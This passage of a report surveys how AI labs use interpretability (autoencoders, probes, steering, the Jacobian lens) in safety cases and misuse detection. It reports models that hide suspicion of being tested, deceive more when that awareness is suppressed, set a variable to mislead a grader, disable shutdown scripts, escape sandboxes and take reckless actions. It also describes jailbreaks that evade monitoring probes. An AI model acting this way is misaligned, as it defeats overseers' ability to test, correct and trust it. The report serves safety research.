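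Another weakness is that the verbaliser is a whole language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. A probe has little capacity to do this because it is a weighted sum. The verbaliser could also miss information that a model cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular cue sets off, where the model may be unable to name the cue although other methods can detect it.

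Finally, NLAs take a lot of compute. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so it is impractical to cover a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine, and they cannot run an NLA over everything a model does in training.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a way to read activations called the Jacobian lens, in a paper on what they call verbalizable representations. A Jacobian is a table in which each entry shows how much one output number would change if one input number changed slightly. For a chosen layer, the researchers calculate how small changes in the activations would affect the model's output, do this at many positions in many texts, and average the results into a single table *J*. To read a new activation *h*, they multiply it by *J* and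 see which words score highest. This takes far less computation than having a language model write a description.

The readout is a short, changing list of words that the model has not written. These words name the concepts the model is reasoning with at that moment, rather than repeating the input or predicting the next token. In the earlier question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good readout would include "Texas" before the model answered "Austin".

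Anthropic calls these patterns the J-space and has tested whether Claude relies on them. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost its higher-order abilities.

A model working out a plan to deceive would presumably need the kind of reasoning that depends on the J-space, so auditors could reasonably look there. But a bad habit the model had learned to carry out automatically might never appear there. The lens also finds concepts that a model could put into words, so, like NLAs, it may not capture concepts the model couldn't.

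The readout is also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, attribute part of the noise to averaging, which weights every position equally although some contribute mostly noise. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group and combines the tables, in practice mostly by discarding groups that give poor readouts. The resulting single table per layer surfaced the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They ask readers to treat the work as they would a colleague's preliminary experiments. The experiments study how models reason in general, so they count as research only.

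### Suspicion that the model does not write down

Anthropic has made more use of internal evidence on a narrower question, whether a model behaves well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. One test for Claude Opus 4.6 checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned the possibility of a test, but the NLA's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

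Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, had the NLA describe the activations at those tokens, and counted the response if any description referred to a test. They counted more than 5% of responses on ten of 16 alignment and capability evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic gives the rate as 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of programming ability. The rate was below 1% on real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

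The percentages are hard to interpret on their own, because they would change if the researchers sampled more or fewer tokens. In the blackmail test, the method found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, apparently because 50 tokens are a small part of a long response. Nobody can observe what the model "really" believed, so the researchers checked whether measured suspicion fell when they rewrote test questions to look like real requests. For instance, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just run the analysis in a laboratory. Measured suspicion was equal or lower on all eleven rewritten evaluations, although several of the differences were within the noise.

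When a model suspects that it is being tested, Anthropic's researchers check whether the suspicion changed its behaviour by suppressing it with steering and running the test again. They record the activations for a prompt that states that the model is undergoing testing, and subtract the activations for a matching prompt that does not. The difference is a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". During the evaluation they subtract this direction at every layer, at strengths up to about a tenth of the typical size of an activation, where the model generally stays coherent. In the audit of Opus 4.6, they applied this to nine alignment evaluations. In six, the model showed almost no suspicion, written or unwritten, even before steering. In the other three, both kinds fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

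When Anthropic suppressed the representation of being tested in Claude Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour increased more sharply than in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model in April 2026. The result suggests that Opus 4.7 was more honest when it recognised a test, so ordinary tests made it look better than it was. But a steering direction calculated from two prompts could also carry some general caution, and removing that caution could produce deception unrelated to tests.

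One way to guard against such side effects is to compare the steering with a random push of the same kind. In a small experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but told it in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" throughout the NLA's description of the activation and converted the difference between the two versions into a steering direction. Adding this direction at a single token made the model give odd numbers much more often than adding a random one did. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's answers, and the result does not seem to replicate in the version of the model that customers use.

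### Finding the causes of misbehaviour

Auditors also use internal evidence to explain misbehaviour that other tests have found. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a native speaker of that language well before the model wrote any of it. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, then searched the data and found such examples.

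A second case was closer to deception. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the disagreement. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to hide it. They traced the connections between features, which confirmed that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's.

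Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. This finding is more serious if the model represented the rule and broke it anyway than if the concept of a forbidden action became active merely because the prompt mentioned forbidden actions. A feature for transgression would be active in both cases, so its activation alone can't distinguish between them.

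The question became pressing after Claude directed attacks at real systems. During some cybersecurity tests, Anthropic explains, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The attacks are mainly evidence of a badly run test if Claude took the targets to be simulated, but they are evidence about its aims if it represented the targets as possibly real and carried on. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration, not to misaligned goals, and it later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled the matter better, according to thezvi's newsletter.

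Anthropic carried out its own alignment assessment of the incidents and signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent one. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with METR's investigators. In all of these cases, people learned of the problem from the model's behavior and used interpretability to diagnose it.

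### How far the safety conclusions depend on internal evidence

Anthropic's published arguments for releasing its models often mention interpretability but seldom give it much weight. For Opus 4.6, the company wrote a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. The report claims, among other things, that the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment. Anthropic's list of evidence for this claim includes the model's unreliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to sabotage, a study of whether its written reasoning is faithful, and exercises on deliberately flawed models, and ends with "exploratory" interpretability.

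Two months later, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders and other methods to look for evaluation awareness, deception and manipulation in Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a more capable class of models. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of that model's system card, reports internal evidence suggesting that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from one audit. In another transcript, the model used a macro (a shortcut in code) after being told not to, and set a variable to indicate that it had used none. The NLA's description of the model's activations presented the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. Similar analyses have since become routine.

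Anthropic released its most recent models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, with stricter safeguards in Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Anthropic based its assessment on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research.

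Internal evidence could also matter more for a model like Mythos 5.2. Anthropic placed it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running code, and gave it more than 1,800 tasks, most of which could be solved only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

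Part of the improvement could therefore come from the model recognizing tests better. Opus 5.5, released in September, is somewhat reassuring because it escaped in only 3.3% of the tasks and voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 did. Suppressing the suspicion inside Mythos 5.2 and running the same tasks again would give better evidence.

Anthropic also rates misalignment risk for its models, and the rating has worsened from "very low" to "low". The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first gave the risk as "low", which the company corrected to "very low". In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found no new concerning alignment properties and repeated the "very low" rating for Fable 5. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cited the company's August Risk Report and reported "increased uncertainty" after the cybersecurity incidents.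 The added uncertainty came from Claude's behavior in the incidents, not from a discovery about its internals. The rating for Mythos 5.2 is "low".

Anthropic justified the rating for Mythos 5.2 by listing what had changed in a set of eight claims since its last assessment. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model's greater abilities weakened two of the claims, but that Anthropic considered both conclusions overdetermined, meaning they had more support than they needed. If so, neither claim depends on any single kind of evidence, including interpretability. The writer thinks the arguments mostly still hold, but worries that a company that only updates an old argument will keep it too long, because each small change is easy to dismiss.

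The table assigns a degree of reliance to the main conclusions for which Anthropic has cited internal evidence.

| Conclusion | Model | Role of internal evidence | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk is low | Mythos 5.2 | One of four kinds of evidence | Supporting |
| The model could not have undermined its alignment assessment | Opus 4.6 | One of at least six lines of evidence, described as exploratory | Supporting |
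| The model suspects tests more often than it writes | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Almost the only evidence | Necessary, but for a warning |
| Good behaviour may depend partly on recognising a test | Opus 4.7 | Steering produced the result | Necessary, but for a warning |
| Reckless actions occur although the model represents them as transgressive | Mythos 5 | Interprets behaviour that tests found | Diagnostic |
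| The unreported tool result was not a planned deception | Opus 4.6 | Explains one kind of error | Diagnostic |
| Faulty training data caused replies in foreign languages | Opus 4.6 | Suggested where to search | Diagnostic |

Internal evidence is necessary only in the two rows where it gives reasons to doubt the tests. Without it, Anthropic would have thought better of Opus 4.7 and could still have released it, and the argument for release would have looked stronger. Finding reasons to doubt tests is a worthwhile use of interpretability, and imperfect methods can do it, because a single confirmed case of a model suspecting a test without saying so shows that the test is less informative than it seemed.

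### METR's review of the Risk Report

METR has examined Anthropic's assessments as well as its models. According to thezvi, it questioned the Risk Report's method but agreed that the risk is low. A separate METR report, published on 5 November, criticises more sharply how Anthropic described the speed of its own research. METR's staff spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees, and read the public and private versions of the August Risk Report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes their view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's redactions limited the detail that METR could publish.

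Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up as well. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the Responsible Scaling Policy. He did not address the charge that the Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

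The complaint about research speed affects how much interpretability Anthropic has said it will do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said the model did not cross it. The next day, in an update to the filing for its stock-market listing, the company disclosed that it had determined that it met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. thezvi argues that Mythos 5.2 already meets it.

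The policy's plan to include mechanistic interpretability in alignment assessments is tied to the same threshold, and by the company's determination, that plan is now due.

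## Google DeepMind's use of interpretability as one aid among several

Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, published in April 2025, does not depend on interpretability succeeding. Over the rest of that year, the company's interpretability researchers became less hopeful about fully understanding a model. The interpretability method Google has since relied on most in its work on Gemini is the probe, which is also the simplest.

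### Two lines of defence

Shah and colleagues plan for AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the aims its developers intended. This gets harder once the model is more capable than the people judging its answers, so the judges need help from AI, which Shah and colleagues call amplified oversight. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Developers train the model on the resulting judgements and look for unusual situations in which it might still behave badly. The second is to limit the harm a misaligned model can do, through monitoring and the kind of security controls companies use against untrusted insiders.

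Research on uncertainty estimation, safer design patterns and interpretability could strengthen these defences. A monitor that estimates its uncertainty can pass doubtful cases to a more careful check. Safer design patterns give up some performance for safety, such as by making an agent ask before doing anything irreversible. Interpretability might expose a model that only appears aligned, or show whether a model's explanation matches the computation behind its answer. But Shah and colleagues called the field "still quite nascent" and said it had not yet made such uses possible.

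Shah and colleagues described four ways to argue that a model is not dangerously misaligned. The developer can argue that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried, that people would notice and stop any harmful action, that training gave the model the right aims, or that the developer understands the model well enough to certify that its outputs are safe. Only the last argument has to rest on understanding the model itself, and they thought developers were far from being able to make it. For models at the time, they recommended the first argument but warned that it might soon stop applying.

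### The confidence each use demands

Interpretability methods differ in how much confidence they justify. A probe finds a correlation, which can mislead. Researchers can be more confident when they change something inside a model and its behaviour changes as predicted. They can be most confident when they trace a behaviour to the mathematical operations in the model's weights, but nobody had done that for anything beyond toy language models. Shah and colleagues graded seven families of methods on this scale. They rated five low, including probes, autoencoders and steering, two that involve tracing causes inside the model medium, and none high.

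They also listed six uses for interpretability in dealing with misalignment, and graded how much confidence each one needs.

| Use | What interpretability would contribute | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment evaluations | Check whether a model that passes its tests only appears aligned | Any, but high if a safety case depends on it |
| Faithful reasoning | Check whether written reasoning matches the model's computation | Any, though more is better |
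| Debugging failures | Suggest why a model misbehaved | Low |
| Monitoring | Flag bad behaviour while the model is in use | Any, but high for a very reliable monitor |
| Red teaming | Guide the search for inputs that make a model fail | Low |
| Amplified oversight | Give human judges information about the model's reasoning | Complicated, since the method must mainly resist being gamed |

Debugging and red teaming need the least confidence in interpretability because people can check the results in other ways. If an interpretability tool suggests that a certain phrase will make a model misbehave, the red team can try the phrase. A wrong suggestion wastes time, but it doesn't lead anyone to think an unsafe model is safe. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the words that most affected a model's output cut the time needed to find failures by 35%.

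Alignment evaluations can also make some use of a weak method, because even an unreliable warning is worth following up, though a finding of no danger is harder to use. Shah and colleagues imagined an exhaustive examination of a very capable model's internals as the last step before release, which is close to Amodei's brain scan. One ambitious version would list every feature in the model and inspect each for danger, which they thought was probably out of reach with existing methods.

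The grade for amplified oversight is "complicated" because developers would use interpretability to help train the model, and the model might learn to defeat it. Shah and colleagues warn that training against an interpretability method makes the method untrustworthy as evidence of safety. Amodei gives the same reason for keeping interpretability as a test set.

Shah and colleagues do not rank the six uses, but most are undemanding, which fits the plan's aim of being "anytime", that is, quick for developers to put into practice if powerful AI arrived early. The plan therefore favours safeguards that fit the way companies already train models. An argument that rests on fully understanding a model does not suit this aim, since it is worth little until the science is finished. A rough probe that flags suspicious prompts is useful now, and developers can replace it with a better one later.

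The paper calls for significant investment in basic science. Its guess is that interpretability would be much more beneficial if it provided enough confidence for a company to use it to decide whether to release a model. By then, Google DeepMind's own experiments with sparse autoencoders had given some reason to doubt that interpretability would soon provide that much confidence.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

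Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers could not check directly whether an autoencoder had found them. They usually measured how well it rebuilt a model's activations from a small number of active features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out to test whether autoencoders helped with a task that people might care about for other reasons, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

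Google DeepMind's researchers expected autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation vector, so it can pick up accidental cues in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful autoencoder features should be less prone to this, and so work better on jailbreaks it has not seen.

Smith and colleagues tested this on a nine-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, Google's openly available model. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples built from harmful and harmless requests in two public datasets. They disguised some harmful requests with four jailbreaks, one of which told the model to play a television character. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and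 two new ways of making harmful-looking requests harmless.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fitted the training examples and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples, where the researchers had expected it to do better.

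One possible explanation was that Google had trained the autoencoders on general text, whereas the task concerned conversations with a chatbot. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. It too did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder discards some of the information that reveals harmful intent. The researchers could not say why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe was combining many other concepts, or it may have one that the autoencoder failed to learn.

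The autoencoders did help with cleaning the data, by revealing that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether the prompt ended in a bracket. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison, and point out that this may have favoured the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned the wrong cues. But this advantage may not be unique to autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the Gemma work, found that simpler methods could detect bad data about as well. It also tested probes under difficult conditions and found that autoencoders occasionally did better on individual datasets. However, the researchers found no way of adding autoencoder probes to a set of standard ones that consistently improved the results.

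Explained variance, the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality, also turned out to be a poor guide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading types recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Anthropic's researchers also score their natural language autoencoders by explained variance, so a high score there needs support from other tests.

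Smith and colleagues made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. In their view, their own result was not enough to justify the change, but other groups had also had poor results using autoencoders to steer models and to remove knowledge from them. The team argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods.

The Gemma experiment tested one property of one fairly small model, and the researchers had labelled examples of that property. The result therefore counts against using autoencoders to monitor for a known danger. It is much weaker evidence about their value to an auditor who does not know what to look for, as in Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment. Smith and colleagues still thought autoencoders promising for that kind of investigation.

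### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main aim. Anthropic's interpretability team later described a similar change. Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, had told the interviewer Robert Wiblin before the announcement that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead. The announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, proposes that researchers choose problems on the way to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well and use whatever methods solve them.

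One reason was the team's disappointment with the progress of interpretability. The team acknowledged successes, such as finding that models plan ahead and explaining some cases of apparent deception, but all of them had come from a very incomplete understanding of the models. Autoencoders still missed much of what models compute, and the error showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts compensate, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Existing methods also worked poorly on long chains of thought and on models that act over many steps, both of which are central to how people now use AI.

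The team also saw new opportunities because models had begun to show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks. The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering against the model's awareness of being tested raised the measured rate of misalignment from 0% to about 8%. The steering direction came from a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

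The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and thinks AGI is likely enough within two to five years that it particularly values results in that period. This applies the April plan's "anytime" reasoning to the choice of research projects.

Under the new approach, a project starts from what the team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal such as identifying hidden aims in future AI systems. Researchers then choose a proxy task that can give a clear result on today's models. For hidden aims, the task might resemble Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

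Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and measured progress by reconstruction error. The researchers found designs that lowered the error but couldn't say what the lower error made possible. They now think they learned much more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent, and that they would have progressed faster if they had started with those tasks.

A proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss any model that deceives more carefully. Researchers therefore have to keep checking that success on the task is still evidence of progress toward the goal.

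The team also recommends trying simple methods first, even when they don't involve a model's internals. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer set to shut down before the model had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Examining the internals of such a large model would have taken substantial resources, so the researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. They changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after this change.

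The team's researchers used to think that white-box methods were inherently more rigorous than black-box methods. They now believe that either kind of evidence can mislead, and that rigour comes from testing an explanation in several ways. If they are right, a finding does not deserve extra weight in a safety case merely because it came from a model's activations.

### Objections to the turn

The team concedes that short projects with quick feedback might miss the big discoveries, and it reports disagreement among its own members. It recommends checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory idea is working, though a researcher who still has ideas can carry on. It argues that curiosity-driven research is already over-represented because most researchers enjoy it, so the next researcher to enter the field would do more good by working on practical problems.

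In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic named Richard took the objection further, arguing that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the April plan, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work, and that such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI without a deep theory of intelligence.

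Shah and Richard then disagreed on a narrower point, whether developers need to know in advance that a method has worked. Shah thinks that monitoring models' reasoning, limiting what they can do and helping people oversee them could each prevent a catastrophe, but perhaps without anyone knowing beforehand that misalignment has been solved. Richard wants more research that would provide this knowledge, and regards it as one mark of a scientific rather than an engineering approach.

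Developers can make a safety case without knowing that a model is aligned, although the need to persuade people before the model is in use seems to favour Richard's position. Under the April plan, they can argue instead that they would notice and prevent a harmful action, and can test this by having a red team make the model misbehave. The pragmatic approach suits this kind of argument, but it is much less useful for showing that the model has no harmful aims.

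Another commenter questioned whether problems in today's models are good stand-ins for those in future models. One simple technique forces a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. The commenter expects this to work less well as more capable models learn to recognise the trick, so success today may be misleading. He suggested training models to recognise it and then comparing methods on them. One of the post's authors agreed that such a model could be useful for testing a specific prediction, but doubted that open-ended research on it would reveal much about real systems, and preferred to study problems that arise on their own when a good example exists.

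The team first answers "Maybe?" to the charge that it is simply giving up. It accepts that it has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making AGI go well, which it does not think requires complete reverse-engineering.

### Probes for Gemini

Google's most practical use of internal evidence has been in detecting misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to identify because a request to exploit a vulnerability can look very much like a request to fix one. Having another language model read every prompt instead could double the cost of running the service if that model is as capable as the first. The probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper than the language-model monitors it was compared with.

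Long prompts were the main difficulty. A basic linear probe scores each token and takes the average over all *n* tokens in the prompt:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *h*ⱼ

In an invented example, an averaging probe scores each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request +10 and every other token −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is +1.2, and the probe flags it. If the user pastes the same request into 900,000 tokens of computer code, the average falls almost to −1 and the probe doesn't flag it. The averaging probe failed in the same way in tests, where it missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

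Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem but causes false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to contain one high-scoring token. One such probe caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of harmless ones. For their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise, a probe that takes a weighted average within every run of ten neighbouring tokens, with more weight on the tokens that matter most, and reports the highest of these averages. A single high-scoring token then has less effect, and a short attack still stands out.

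They trained the probe only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The table compares its error rates with those of the averaging probe and of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor.

| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
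| False alarms on harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten to evade detection missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

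In the overall error, false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks because attacks are rare. If, for example, one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks in a million prompts, based on its detection rate for short attacks, and would raise about 7,000 false alarms. Only about one in 80 flagged prompts would be an attack, so Google could not sensibly block them all.

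Kramár and colleagues therefore combine the probe with a language model. The probe clears prompts it scores very low, flags those it scores very high, and passes the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination can make fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of prompts. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The paper's claim that one of its probes outperforms all the language models is doubtful, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a lower overall error than any probe in its results.

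The probes are weakest against attackers who adapt. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as stories that hid the request, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. They also found that every method they tested let through some publicly known jailbreaks.

Linear probes performed almost perfectly on Gemma, but that test used short prompts and a broad idea of harm, and took the highest score in each prompt. On long prompts about hacking, the simplest probes failed badly, and probes needed careful design to be useful.

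Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the successful deployment of probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. However, their error rates come from tests they designed and could differ in live use, especially as attackers learn what gets through.

### Degrees of reliance in Google DeepMind's safety case

Under the Frontier Safety Framework, as Shah and colleagues describe it, Google DeepMind can argue that a model is safe because tests indicate it cannot cause the harm in question. This inability argument does not use evidence from activations, so interpretability is only research here and does not support the conclusion.

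For a model that does have dangerous capabilities, Google has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. These safeguards include probes, along with training the model to refuse, restricting access and having people or other models review outputs. The probes count as supporting evidence, because Google could still make its argument without them by having language models read all the traffic. But that would cost far more, and if Google was unwilling to pay for it, the probes would become close to necessary in practice. Red teams test from the outside how well the combined system works.

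The probe is also not quite the kind of interpretability that the companies' researchers set out to do. In its December post, the team reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for using a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour. A probe that blocks requests for help with hacking falls outside that definition, because it uses the internals without explaining anything. It can be an effective safeguard even if nobody knows what Gemini represents when the probe's score is high.

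Interpretability researchers also contributed to the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro by searching transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning for strange behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions signs of evaluation awareness and apparent frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". The safety report discusses this work only briefly. The work identified behaviour to investigate but did not provide a reason to consider the model safe. The evidence was also mostly black-box, because the transcripts record what the model wrote. Finding out whether Gemini ever suspected a test without writing so would require evidence from its activations.

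## OpenAI's reliance on training, containment and monitoring

In 2023 OpenAI gave interpretability a specific role in its plan for controlling AI systems smarter than people. In its 2026 safety documents, the company relies instead on training models to behave well, monitoring what they write and do, and containing them. Its researchers still study models' internals, and its monitoring system now includes classifiers that read activations, but OpenAI's main argument for releasing a model depends on neither the research nor the classifiers.

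### The Superalignment plan

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superhuman AI within four years. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement, spread over the four years.

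The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, about as able as a human one, and then run many copies of it. They would first need a way to train such a system on work that people cannot judge unaided, and then a way to check that the training had succeeded. The check would combine an automated search for bad behaviour with an automated search for problems in the model's internals, which Sutskever and Leike called automated interpretability. The team also planned to misalign some models on purpose and see whether the checks caught them, much as Anthropic later did with its hidden-objective model.

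OpenAI's researchers had published a first attempt at the automation two months earlier, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). They showed GPT-4 passages of text marked with how strongly one neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model, responded to each token, and asked it what the neuron was responding to. GPT-4 then had to predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. Each explanation was scored on how well the predictions matched the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, received an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders also judge an explanation by how well another model can reconstruct the activations from it.

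### Departures, and who carried on

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised 20%, citing people who knew its work. Leike then joined Anthropic. William Saunders, who had worked on interpretability in the team, had already left in February.

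Other interpretability researchers stayed. Leo Gao and Dan Mossing, who worked on the 2023 neuron paper, were still publishing from OpenAI with four colleagues in November 2025. Tom Dupré la Tour worked on the company's autoencoders in 2024 and on a study of misaligned "personas" in 2025. Author lists do not show how much computing power the researchers had, and in 2025 Amodei was urging OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability.

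OpenAI kept an interpretability research group but gave up the plan in which interpretability had a set purpose. Whether its commitment weakened depends on whether one judges it by the group or the plan. The group has continued to produce research, but since May 2024 its work has consisted of separate studies, none of which OpenAI presented as a step towards certifying a model.

### Autoencoders and personas

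The first of these studies came out in June 2024, weeks after the team's end, with Sutskever and Leike still among its authors. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues changed how an autoencoder keeps most of its components at zero. The common version penalises the total size of the active components, which also makes each of them smaller than it should be. They dropped the penalty and used

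*f* = TopK(*Eh* + *b*)

where TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Researchers can then choose exactly how many components are active. The largest autoencoder had 16 million components and learned from GPT-4's activations on 40 billion tokens. This is the autoencoder that, as described earlier, failed to capture much of what GPT-4 uses. OpenAI's researchers thought that a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

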